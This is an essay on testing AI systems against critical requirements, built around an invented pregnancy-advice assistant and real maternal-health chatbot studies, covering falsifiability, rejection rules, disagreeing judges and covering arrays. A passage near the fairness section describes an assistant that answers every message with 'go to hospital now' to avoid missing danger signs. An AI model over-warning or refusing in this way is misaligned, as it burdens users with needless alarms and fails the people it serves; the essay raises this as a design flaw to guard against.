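# Testing AI systems against critical requirements when the deployment contexts are too many to test

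## What a critical requirement is, and why testing cannot prove that it holds

A critical requirement is a condition that an AI system must meet before anyone should use it for its purpose. For example, a chatbot that gives health advice must send people with an emergency to urgent care, and a driving system must stop for pedestrians. Developers usually check such conditions by giving the system some test cases and counting the failures.

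People will use the system in far more circumstances than anyone can test beforehand, and they will keep using it for years after testing ends. Each combination of place, language, users, task, equipment and time is a deployment context, and a system that passes in one context may fail in another. Software engineers were already writing about this problem in the 1960s, and philosophers of science had long argued over the related question of whether any number of observations can prove a general law.

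### An invented example: a pregnancy-advice assistant

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an assistant answers pregnancy questions by phone message. Its developer has a list of 25 danger signs, including heavy bleeding. The critical requirement is that when a message describes any of these signs, the reply must tell the sender to seek urgent care. The developer tolerates at most 1 miss in 1,000 danger-sign messages. Of all messages, 2% describe a danger sign.

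At those rates, failures are already hard to find by reading ordinary traffic. Out of every 50,000 messages, about 1,000 describe a danger sign, and an assistant exactly at the limit would miss about one of them.

A test of this requirement consists of a danger-sign message, the assistant's reply, and a decision on whether the reply passed. The judge is whoever or whatever makes that decision, such as a midwife, a fixed rule, or another model. A failure is a reply that does not direct the sender to urgent care. A woman writing in Yoruba at night on a shared phone is in one context, and a nurse in Leeds checking something for a patient is in another.

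### From falsifiable requirements to the limits of testing

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, studied 27 projects that applied AI to problems such as disease, poaching and school failure, and drew from them seven factors that designers ought to consider. The first is "falsifiability and incremental deployment". They define a critical requirement as "an essential condition, resource, or means for a capability to be fully operational", one without which the thing could not or should not work. (The wording is very close to a definition in a Marine Corps University text on military planning. Whether they took it from there is unclear.)

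The "should not" matters more than the "could not" because it is harder to notice. If the phone network goes down, the assistant cannot work, and everyone notices. An assistant that overlooks danger signs keeps sending fluent, friendly replies. Floridi and colleagues mention a real case from a BBC News investigation, in which a mental health chatbot for children answered a child's explicit report of sexual abuse without understanding it.

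Their other main term, falsifiability, comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he saw a logical asymmetry between verifying and refuting. No number of observations can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. So even a thousand correct replies would not prove that the assistant never misses a danger sign, though a single miss would disprove it. Popper also insisted on setting the criteria for refutation beforehand.

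Floridi and colleagues call a requirement falsifiable if it has been specified and can be tested empirically. Some published safety claims don't meet this standard. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 56 safety claims in the documentation of AI models, and its procedure first excludes any that can't be assessed by prompting the model and reading its responses, such as claims about internal components that outsiders can't access.

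The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. If nobody can check a system's critical requirements, nobody should regard the system as trustworthy. So the requirements, safety above all, have to be falsifiable.
2. To know for sure that the system is safe, someone would have to test it in every possible context.
3. A test in every possible context would simply be the deployment. Floridi and colleagues compare it to a map that has grown as large as its territory.
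4. Complete certainty is therefore out of reach.
5. A test can still turn up a context in which a requirement fails.
6. So developers can find out that a system is not trustworthy, but they cannot find out that it is.

Step 3 is the most important. The assistant will receive some messages phrased in ways that nobody has used yet, from women who are not yet pregnant. To see them all, a developer would have to release the assistant first, and any failures would already have affected the women who sent the messages. Even a complete record of last year's messages would not include next year's, so the developer cannot be certain that the requirement holds after release either.

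The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in *Structured programming* (1969). He wrote that the possible inputs are so numerous that testing a sample of them can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He proposed proving a program correct from its text, which is much harder to do for a large neural network.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes an exception for functions that take only a finite set of inputs, since trying every input proves such a function correct. Suppose the developer replaced free text with a menu of 25 buttons, one for each danger sign, and a fixed reply behind each button. Twenty-five tests would then establish what the program does when someone presses a button, though not whether a frightened person presses the right one. The assistant reads free text, so it cannot be tested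 exhaustively in this way.

### Support by degrees

The main objection is that evidence can support a claim without proving it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says bluntly that "Popper was wrong." Scientific evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without proving or disproving it.

The standard way to make this exact is Bayesian. The odds that the requirement holds after the test are the odds before the test multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the test result if the requirement holds divided by its probability if the requirement fails. A result supports the requirement more strongly the less likely a bad system was to produce it. On this view, Popper was still right to value severe tests, because a bad system would probably not pass them.

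Suppose that the assistant handles 100 danger-sign messages in a row correctly. If its true miss rate were 1 in 10, this would happen only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the developer can nearly rule out that rate. If the true rate were 1 in 100, it would happen more than a third of the time, and at the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, about nine times in ten. The result is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the tolerated rate as at a rate ten times worse. This supports the tolerated rate, but it is very little evidence on which to release a medical product.

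Refutation is also a matter of degree. The Popperian asymmetry is clearest for a requirement that allows no exceptions, but the assistant's requirement allows 1 miss in 1,000. A single miss therefore refutes nothing, since an assistant well inside the limit will eventually produce one. Ten misses in the first hundred messages would be strong evidence that the assistant exceeds the limit. Someone also has to decide whether an apparent miss was real. The judge may have misread the reply, or the test message may have described something that is not on the list of 25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper compared accepting a counter-instance to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) recasts falsification as the gradual elimination of rival explanations. Its example is the discovery of Neptune. An apparent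 anomaly did not refute the accepted theory of gravitation, because the theory offered a good rival explanation, a planet that nobody had yet seen.

Engineers who have to sign off dangerous systems already write an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about the system. As *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the practice, they accept the claim once the weight of its evidence passes some threshold. They also limit the claim's scope. A sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This claim covers one task in approved environments and does not guarantee safety even there.

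Floridi and colleagues nearly concede the point when they write that trustworthiness entails a high probability that the system will do good or at least do no harm. (*Designing AI for Social Good*, an earlier version of the paper by Cowls, King and colleagues, lacks this sentence but otherwise makes the same argument.) If trustworthiness is a matter of high probability, then test results that raise the probability bear on whether a system is trustworthy. Step 6 is therefore too strong as it stands, because the argument establishes only that testing cannot make anyone certain.

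That weaker conclusion still matters, because the support that a test gives depends on how closely the tested cases resemble future ones. A hundred acceptable replies to messages that a midwife wrote in careful English are good evidence of how the system handles careful English. More tests of that kind won't show how far the results apply to messages written hurriedly in Yoruba. Much smaller changes can also shift measured safety considerably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

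The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that the diversity of uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a system can fail. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. It also notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. So the Bayesian reply is right in principle, but the numbers it needs are often missing for these systems.

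### The four-part cycle, and how few systems get through it

If developers cannot test everything first and release afterwards, they have to mix the two. This is awkward. As Floridi and colleagues point out, some hazards may only show themselves once testing is under way, yet nobody should test software in the real world unless it is safe to do so. Their answer is a cycle with four parts, given here with the assistant filled in:

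1. **Make the most critical requirements falsifiable.** The developer writes down the 25 danger signs, the reply that each one demands and the limit of 1 miss in 1,000.
2. **Test them in a protected context.** Staff write danger-sign messages and a midwife reads the replies. No pregnant woman depends on the outcome.
3. **If the requirements survive, widen.** The developer moves to more contexts, perhaps one clinic with a nurse checking every reply, then several clinics, then a second language. Less critical requirements can join the tests at this point.
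4. **Throughout, be ready to halt or change the deployment** as soon as hazardous or otherwise unwanted effects appear.

Between rounds, the developers also correct any assumptions that the last round showed to be false. For example, the developers of a wildlife-patrol planner had assumed fairly flat ground and had to correct this. Floridi and colleagues cite Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles as a working example. Manufacturers there first test limited autonomy in special zones, then test higher levels once trust in the vehicles has grown.

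The cycle makes more sense on the Bayesian reading than on the strict one. If passing a test gave no reason to expect good behaviour in the next context, a developer would be no more justified in widening the release after a pass than before it. Floridi and colleagues write of "incrementally improving levels of trustworthiness", which suggests that they also see trustworthiness as a matter of degree.

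Few systems built for social good seem to get far into the cycle. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate, monitor or pursue other goals in areas like public health and disaster response. Only 28 of the papers reported any test with real users or any deployment. Of those, 23 were small-scale tests, a category that includes studies with recruited participants, and 5 were field deployments. Another 46 papers were purely conceptual, with nothing to test yet, and 33 went no further than simulation, so at least 79 of the 112 had not got past the second part of the cycle. Four more were classed as "various", which leaves one paper unaccounted for.

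These counts are less certain than they look. Two language models did much of the coding from titles and abstracts alone, so they would have missed any field trial that an abstract left out. On a check sample of 50 papers, which the researchers had deliberately stocked with hard cases, each model agreed with the human coder about deployment 70% of the time. The true number of field deployments may well be higher than 5, but it would have to be several times higher to change the overall conclusion. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) had already remarked that much of this research had not yet had any tangible social impact, in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a survey that drew on 1,176 conference papers from 2008 to 2019. The arrival of language-model agents has not made an obvious difference. Nemkova and colleagues found some real-world test or deployment in 28% of the earlier papers and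 25% of the recent ones.

In 82 of the 112 papers they reviewed, the researchers found no mention of a place where the system would operate, and only 14 papers named a particular country, city, region or population. A developer who has not said where a system will run, or for whom, cannot list the contexts in which its critical requirements have to hold.

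## Writing a requirement that a test can refute

Nobody can refute the claim that an assistant "is safe", because it doesn't define unsafe behavior. After any bad result, the developer could say they meant a different kind of safety. To specify in advance which behavior would violate the requirement, the developer has to settle seven things, which the table shows for the pregnancy-advice assistant.

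| Part | What it settles | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harm to prevent | A woman with a dangerous condition gets treatment late because of a reply |
| Triggering situation | When the requirement applies | A message describes at least one of the 25 danger signs |
| Required behaviour | What the system must then do | The reply opens by telling the sender to seek urgent care now, in the language she wrote in |
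| Scope of use | Where the claim should hold | Typed messages in English or Yoruba, sent during pregnancy by the woman or by someone writing for her |
| Judge | Who decides whether a reply passed | Two midwives working separately, with a senior midwife to settle disagreements |
| Tolerated failure rate | How many misses are acceptable, and how sure the developer must be | At most 1 miss in 1,000 danger-sign messages in each language, with 95% confidence |
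| Response to failure | What happens next | Before release, the developer does not release. In use, nurses take over the replies until the developer finds the cause |

Defining the triggering situation can take a lot of work. Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service on which nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month from Indian families, and a language model flags possible emergencies for them. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that used a flat list of danger signs, much like the invented list of 25. The clinicians replaced it with 231 rules, many of which included conditions. For example, they considered reduced movement of the baby an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first, and burning urination an emergency only with a fever. With these rules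 instead of the list, the same model caught 83.7% of the real emergencies in a test set of 427 messages, up from 56.5%. The flat list would also have been a poor definition of an emergency for a test.

Small differences in the required behaviour can also change the result. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a maternal-health chatbot for India on 450 queries in three languages, and counted any escalation as correct, whether to immediate or same-day care. The chatbot missed 4 immediate emergencies by that standard. It advised only same-day care for another 14, so a test that required immediate care would have found 18 failures in the same replies. The two Indian projects also require different behaviour for the same symptom. MATRI sends a pregnant woman who reports reduced fetal movement to same-day care, while Noora Health treats this as an emergency from the second trimester.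 MATRI's escalation messages were at first available only in English, which is why the table specifies the sender's language.

### Scope of use

Engineers who work on automated vehicles call the scope of use the operational design domain. It might include dry motorways by day and exclude snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards for describing it, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883.

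For a text assistant, "messages in Hindi" is an imprecise scope because it leaves the script unspecified. Noora Health's users usually type Indian languages in Roman letters, and *Script Gap* (2025) compared how well models sort maternal-health messages in Roman and native script. According to Jagga and colleagues, the study found that F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed emergencies and false alarms, was up to 24 points lower for Roman script. The invented developer faces the same problem with Yoruba, which people often type on phones without tone marks. If the developer doesn't specify whether the scope includes those messages, they can dismiss a failure on one as out of scope.

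*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) doubts that ordinary requirements can capture an AI system's surroundings, because the surroundings are too complex and diverse. It proposes starting from a probabilistic description of the situations the system will meet, from which a tester can draw test cases. This would be a lot of work for a small charity, but unlike a list of contexts, it includes how common each context is. Without that, the overall failure rate has no definite value. Suppose that 90% of danger-sign messages are in English and the rest are in Yoruba, and that the assistant misses 1 in 2,000 of the English messages and 1 in 200 of the Yoruba ones. The overall rate is 0.95 in 1,000, just inside the limit, although Yoruba speakers face five times the tolerated rate. The words "in each language" in the table mean that this assistant would fail the requirement.

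### "Never" requirements and rate requirements

Some requirements allow no failures, so a single confirmed failure refutes them. For example, the developer might require that the assistant never show one sender's messages to another.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a requirement that a model never write something is likely to fail eventually if enough people use the model. One solution is to move the critical step into ordinary code. In Noora Health's current system, the model only extracts symptoms and circumstances from the message, and fixed rules then decide whether they amount to an emergency. Engineers can therefore require that the system never fail to flag an emergency when the model reports a seizure, and they can check this like any other code. The requirement that the model recognise the word "jhatkay" as a description of fits must still be stated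 as a rate. With this split, the system caught 81.0% of emergencies, against 83.7% when the model applied the rules itself, a difference within the margin of error.

A rate requirement needs a rejection rule, which sets how many misses will lead the developer to conclude that the system fails. Suppose the midwives test the assistant on 1,000 danger-sign messages. An assistant exactly at the limit would miss one on average, but by chance it would miss three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. If the developer wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting an assistant that is just good enough, it should reject at four or more misses.

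This rule alone is too lenient for a medical product. An assistant that misses 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, would escape rejection about 86% of the time. The 95% confidence in the table puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may claim that the assistant meets the limit only if an assistant that broke it would have had at most a 5% chance of doing as well. A thousand messages cannot establish this, since an assistant exactly at the limit would miss none of them 37% of the time. Even with no misses, the test would need about 3,000 messages. After 1,000 messages, four or more misses refute the requirement, and zero to three leave it undecided, which is not enough for release.

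The developer has to set these numbers before the test. Otherwise, someone who sees four misses can decide that the cut-off was five, or keep adding messages until the ratio looks better. *Article 9* of the EU AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

### Judges who disagree

Two clinicians at Noora Health separately labelled 769 real messages as emergencies or non-emergencies, using the same patient information. They agreed on 83%. Since both called most messages non-emergencies, they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa here was 0.626, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the two clinicians disagreed,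 they used the senior clinician's label.

This procedure produces a verdict on every message, but the senior clinician can still be wrong. If experts disagree on about one message in six, a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 has no clear meaning for those messages. Other raters disagree more. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, says that two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more on a given rating task.

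The choice of judge can decide whether a system passes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters assessed the same 50 replies and found 52%, 54% and 70% of them appropriate. All four language model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A vote among the models would not have helped much, because judges can share the same error. A judge that works well in one setting also may not work in another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the consistency of model judges varied between languages, so checking a judge in English would be little evidence of how well it judges in Yoruba.

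Part of the remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. "Does the reply open by telling the sender to seek urgent care now?" leaves much less room for disagreement than "Was this reply appropriate?" The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a message describes a danger sign, which the midwives can discuss before the assistant sees any messages.

The developer should keep the messages on which they still disagree, because vague messages are probably hard for the assistant too, and women will send them. The instructions in *Script Gap* are to choose "emergency" when in doubt between "emergency" and "insufficient information". The developer could adopt a similar rule, or set a separate limit for disputed messages and report the results on them separately. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) takes the second approach to testing model judges in software engineering, measuring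 them separately on items where human raters agree and on items where they don't.

The judge's error rate also has to be low compared with the tolerated rate. If a model judge wrongly fails 1% of correct replies, a test of 1,000 messages will produce about ten false misses, and the one or two real misses will be hard to pick out. If the judge overlooks half of the real misses, an assistant that misses at twice the tolerated rate will appear to be exactly at that rate. People can recheck ten apparent misses in an afternoon, but to find the overlooked ones they have to reread replies that passed.

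### When a failed test is not the system's fault

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on the instruments and on background assumptions. Similarly, when a test of the assistant fails, the fault might be in the message, the assistant or the judge.

Jha and colleagues had this problem with early versions of their model judge, which agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. The judge marked guidelines specific to India as incorrect, so good replies failed. It also penalised replies that expressed uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. Agreement improved substantially once the researchers gave the judge the guideline passages and asked whether these supported the reply, instead of letting it rely on its own knowledge.

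A few checks can separate the possible causes:

- **Give the judge replies with known verdicts**, including some plainly bad ones. If it gets these wrong, its verdict on the assistant is worth little.
- **Show the failed reply to another judge** who does not know the first verdict.
- **Look at what reached the assistant.** If the test software cut a message off before the word "bleeding", the failure belongs to the test. But if real messages will pass through the same software, the failure belongs to the system.
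- **Follow the steps inside the system**, where it keeps a record of them.

Noora Health's design makes the last check fairly easy. A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure was 167, and the system did not flag an emergency. The record showed that the model had correctly extracted severe hypertension. But the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk patients, and she was enrolled under general health, so the clinicians had to widen the rule. In another case, someone asked what to do if there was swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had trouble breathing. That false alarm went to the engineers.

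Such records also matter when the system passes a test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that extending test results to other conditions depends on whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons. An assistant that says "go to hospital" only because the message contains the word "hospital" will pass some tests, but it won't give that advice to a woman who needs it and doesn't use the word.

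Developers are more inclined to investigate failures than passes. But if they recheck only the failures, every correction lowers the failure count, so the system looks better after each review even if the judge wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails. Rechecking only the failures would not have shown Jha and colleagues that their judge was passing unsupported claims. The developer should also recheck a random sample of passes, and decide before the test what evidence will be enough to overturn a verdict.

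### Fairness, slow harms and systems that always refuse

"The system is fair" can be tested only after someone chooses among its several meanings. Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city analysed it for bias on characteristics such as age and nationality. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's listing for a reporting project on the case says that the city found biased results in testing and revised the algorithm. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the project. The pilot could show that the revised algorithm was still biased because the city had defined fairness in terms it could measure.

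The measurements also had weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms that investigated the project, notes that the training data came from past investigations and that the city admitted the labels in that data were open to subjective interpretation. If case workers had been quicker to label some groups "investigation-worthy", a test against those labels would have treated the biased labels as correct.

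Different definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B have made a serious error in their applications. A tool finds 80% of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants in each group. These rates are equal across the groups, but the share of flags that are wrong is not. In group A the tool flags 80 people rightly and 90 wrongly, so 53% of its flags are wrong. In group B it flags 160 rightly and 80 wrongly, so 33% are wrong. As long as the groups differ in how common errors are, no tool that wrongly flags anyone can equalise both the rates and the share of wrong flags. A fairness requirement therefore has to state which measure it compares, between which groups, and how large a difference it allows.

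Some harms appear too late for any pre-release test to detect. For example, women who rely on the assistant might skip antenatal visits, and their children's health might suffer years later. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) offers a method for such cases. Evaluators ask the people affected what worries them, name the worry, and look for behaviour that would show it early. In the paper's example, a school worries about over-reliance on a chatbot, so evaluators ask whether teachers and students check its content less and defer to its judgement more.

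The developer could similarly require that, after six months, antenatal attendance among women with the assistant is at most two percentage points lower than among similar women without it. A randomised trial could refute this within a year, though the link between attendance and the children's later health would remain an assumption. The developer needs to choose the early measure carefully, because the easiest things to count may have little to do with the harm. In MATRI's randomised pilot, users of the new system sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as users of the older one. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish any improvement in health. Noora Health has no long-term outcome data yet either, and plans a randomised trial.

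A system that refuses everything, or warns everyone, can satisfy badly designed requirements. An assistant that answered every message with "go to hospital now" would never miss a danger sign, but it would also send women to hospital over routine questions, such as what to eat for breakfast. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues avoid this by assessing accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, and by counting alarmist output as a safety risk alongside missed warning signs.

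So the developer needs a second requirement, such as "at most 5% of messages without a danger sign get an urgent-care reply". Even this permits many false alarms. Of 50,000 messages, 49,000 describe no danger sign, so the limit allows 2,450 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 real danger-sign messages. The developer should state this requirement as a share of harmless messages rather than as the share of warnings that turn out to be right, because the share of correct warnings depends heavily on the mix of messages. Jha and colleagues report that 90.9% of MATRI's escalations were right, but 60% of their test cases needed care. With the same error rates, if only 2% of messages described a danger sign, as with the invented assistant, only about 12% of escalations would be right.

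### Assumptions as requirements

A system can meet its written requirement without protecting the user. For example, an AI assistant might correctly tell a woman at 2 a.m. to seek urgent care when the nearest clinic doesn't open until 8. The requirement protects her only if urgent care is available, and no one had tested whether it was.

Floridi and colleagues want the most critical assumptions, as well as the requirements, to be falsifiable. One of their examples is IBM's cancer software. It relied on US medical protocols that do not apply worldwide, and doctors rejected it. The maternal-health systems contain less obvious assumptions. If a message gives no clue about timing, MATRI treats the sender as pregnant, although the question may concern a newborn. Noora Health's rules often depend on a stored patient profile, and an outdated profile can lead to a wrong classification.

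The developer can find such assumptions by supposing that the assistant passes every test and asking how a woman could still come to harm. She might not be able to read the reply, her husband might have the phone, or the message might arrive hours late. The developer can write each answer as a requirement with its own limit, such as "at least 99% of replies arrive within two minutes" or "at least 95% of women in the area can reach an open clinic within an hour". A survey can refute the second requirement without using AI. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) similarly treats the documents that define an automated vehicle's domain and behaviour as a record of key assumptions about how the vehicle interacts with the open world.

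### What existing standards ask for

The Defense Department's guidebook says that requirements should be testable in principle and feasible to test in practice. It warns that comparisons can be ambiguous. For example, "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak performance or typical performance. The guidebook also says that high-level ethical principles, such as "traceable" and "governable", will be hard to express as testable quantities, and that metrics for them are not well established.

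The guidebook's advice on trading one threshold against another does not suit critical requirements. According to the guidebook, programmes that know more about a system's performance will be able to accept a shortfall on one threshold in return for a surplus on another, provided the mission still succeeds. This is reasonable for range or speed, but a requirement to detect danger signs would no longer be critical if the developer could offset missed signs with faster replies.

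Road-vehicle standards are strongest on hazards and scope. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that two older standards cover different problems: ISO 26262 addresses hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448 addresses functional deficiencies. ISO 21448 fits the assistant better because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a fluent reply that overlooks heavy bleeding.

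UL 4600 covers autonomous products with no human supervisor. It requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for a particular application in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Its lists of things to consider are deliberately incomplete, and according to the scope text on GlobalSpec, design teams should add items relevant to their own operational design domain. But UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. A US bill on autonomous trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set an acceptable level of risk. According to UL Standards & Engagement, manufacturers would have to show that a truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving. The bill's standard depends on which trucks and drivers serve as the baseline, and the Defense Department warns about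 this kind of comparison.

### Who sets the threshold

These documents call for or allow a limit, but someone still has to choose the number. Floridi and colleagues left open who should settle such questions, though they noted that these are closely connected to the legitimacy of decisions made with AI.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that clinical and development teams set the thresholds together, according to the risk of each application. Between them, these teams know how a delay in treatment affects a patient and what the system can achieve. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) objects to leaving such choices to the assessors, arguing that risk assessment often puts technology companies' interests first and that affected citizens need a stronger voice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on how it defines acceptable risk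 and found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what risk levels they would accept.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends involving groups that a system may affect and setting a maximum risk above which nobody deploys the system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) include affected communities in a table of responsibilities that runs from the first idea to monitoring. They have tried their framework on only two real systems, one of which allocates housing assistance, so there is little evidence yet on whether it leads to better thresholds.

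Consultation does not guarantee a good system. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam also asked for feedback from the people Smart Check would affect, and the pilot still failed. Affected people also disagree with each other. A false alarm matters little to a woman who lives beside a hospital, but a great deal to one who has to hire a car at night to get there.

It is probably best to leave the statistics to specialists and ask the women about the trade-off. Suppose that, for every 100,000 messages, a more cautious setting would prevent one missed danger sign and send 2,000 more women to hospital unnecessarily. A midwife can estimate how dangerous the missed case would be, and a statistician can work out how long the test must run. Neither has any special authority on whether preventing that one miss justifies 2,000 needless journeys. The women who would make those journeys did not commission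 the assistant, so they will have a say only if the developer or a regulator asks them before setting the number.

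## Why there are too many contexts, and why one cannot stand in for another

The assistant's requirement so far covers typed messages in English or Yoruba. Suppose the developer now wants to offer 10 languages and three channels: typed text, voice notes and a phone line that reads replies aloud. A message may describe any of the 25 danger signs. The sender may be the woman herself, her partner, another relative or a health worker. She may be in any of five stages of pregnancy, and the assistant either knows her medical history or does not. Multiplying these gives the number of contexts:

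10 × 3 × 25 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 30,000

The original scope, with two languages and one channel, had 2,000 combinations. A few combinations don't count because some symptoms are danger signs only at certain stages of pregnancy, but leaving out one danger sign at one stage removes only 240 of the 30,000.

Two midwives spending two minutes each on every reply would need a combined 2,000 hours to judge one reply per context. One good reply is also very weak evidence of how often the assistant fails in that context. The list of factors is short, and each further yes-or-no factor, such as whether the woman shares her phone, doubles the number of contexts, so ten more would bring it above 30 million.

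### Why the real number has no bound

Messages also vary in wording, which none of these factors covers. One woman writes that she is bleeding heavily, another that she has gone through four towels since lunch, and a third mentions the bleeding at the end of a question about food. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10^60 forms. If only one in a trillion trillion made sense, there would still be 10^36 possible messages.

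Replies also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. With only 100 typical messages possible at each of five turns, there would be 10 billion possible conversations. A danger sign may be spread over several turns, for example with a bad headache in one message and blurred vision three messages later.

If length is limited, the number of possible texts is finite, although nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. The circumstances around the assistant have no such limit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a deployed system usually contains several models inside a larger pipeline, which exchanges data with outside systems. If the assistant looks up the nearest clinic in a directory that someone else maintains, every error in the directory creates a new situation for the assistant. Systems that act through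 tools have many more such connections. A list of research priorities for AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes benchmarks that would close the gap between how reliable AI agents are in evaluations and how reliable they are in real use.

People also find uses that the developer never considered. Floridi and colleagues describe a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to identify biological mechanisms but, in a classroom, inspired engineering students to solve design problems. Similarly, a woman who has given birth might keep asking the pregnancy assistant about her own fever or her baby's, and no list of pregnancy contexts would include her.

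### Covering arrays

Testers of ordinary software also face more combinations than they can try. One solution is a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any small group of factors appears at least once.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline. Each option can be on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. Yet 13 tests are enough to cover all eight on-off patterns of any three options. This is possible because each test sets all ten options at once, so it covers one pattern for each of the 120 possible groups of three.

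In the same way, one test message to the assistant has a value for all six factors, so it covers 15 pairs of values, such as heavy bleeding with Yoruba, and Yoruba with a voice note. The six factors have 811 pairs of values in total. To cover them all, the developer needs at least 250 tests, because each of the 25 danger signs has to appear in each of the 10 languages, and each test message has only one sign and one language. Colbourn gives the general rule that the number of tests can't be lower than the product of the numbers of values in the largest factors, taking two factors for pairs, three for triples and so on.

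| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests | Share of the 30,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 250 | 0.8% |
| Every triple | 1,250 | 4.2% |
| Every combination of four | 5,000 | 16.7% |
| Every combination of five | 15,000 | 50% |
| Every combination of all six | 30,000 | 100% |

An actual array may need more tests than the minimum. Still, the method handles extra factors well. Ten more yes-or-no factors would multiply the number of contexts by 1,024, but the minimum for pairs would stay at 250 because the two largest factors would not change.

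The developer can also use the idea to check existing tests. Someone with 1,000 messages from clinics can list which of the 811 pairs never occur in them. NIST offers a tool for this, and NIST's *Autonomous Systems* suggests that measuring coverage may be more practical than generating a full array when testers are testing a whole system.

Covering every pair still leaves many combinations of three or more conditions untested. The 250 messages would include Yoruba messages about heavy bleeding, and Yoruba voice notes, but perhaps no Yoruba voice note about heavy bleeding. If the assistant fails only on that combination, the developer may not find out.

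### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Whether such gaps matter depends on how many conditions must coincide before a system fails. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted these conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. A single condition, a higher horizontal velocity than that of Ariane 4, triggered the software fault that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket.

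In the NASA system, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%, according to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei. They still consider pairwise testing insufficient for critical software, because it may miss 10% to 40% of the bugs or more. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which it calls effectively exhaustive "(within reason!)".

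The medical data may understate the share of complicated failures. It includes 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 of the records had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. A failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce, so it is probably also less likely to be reported clearly.

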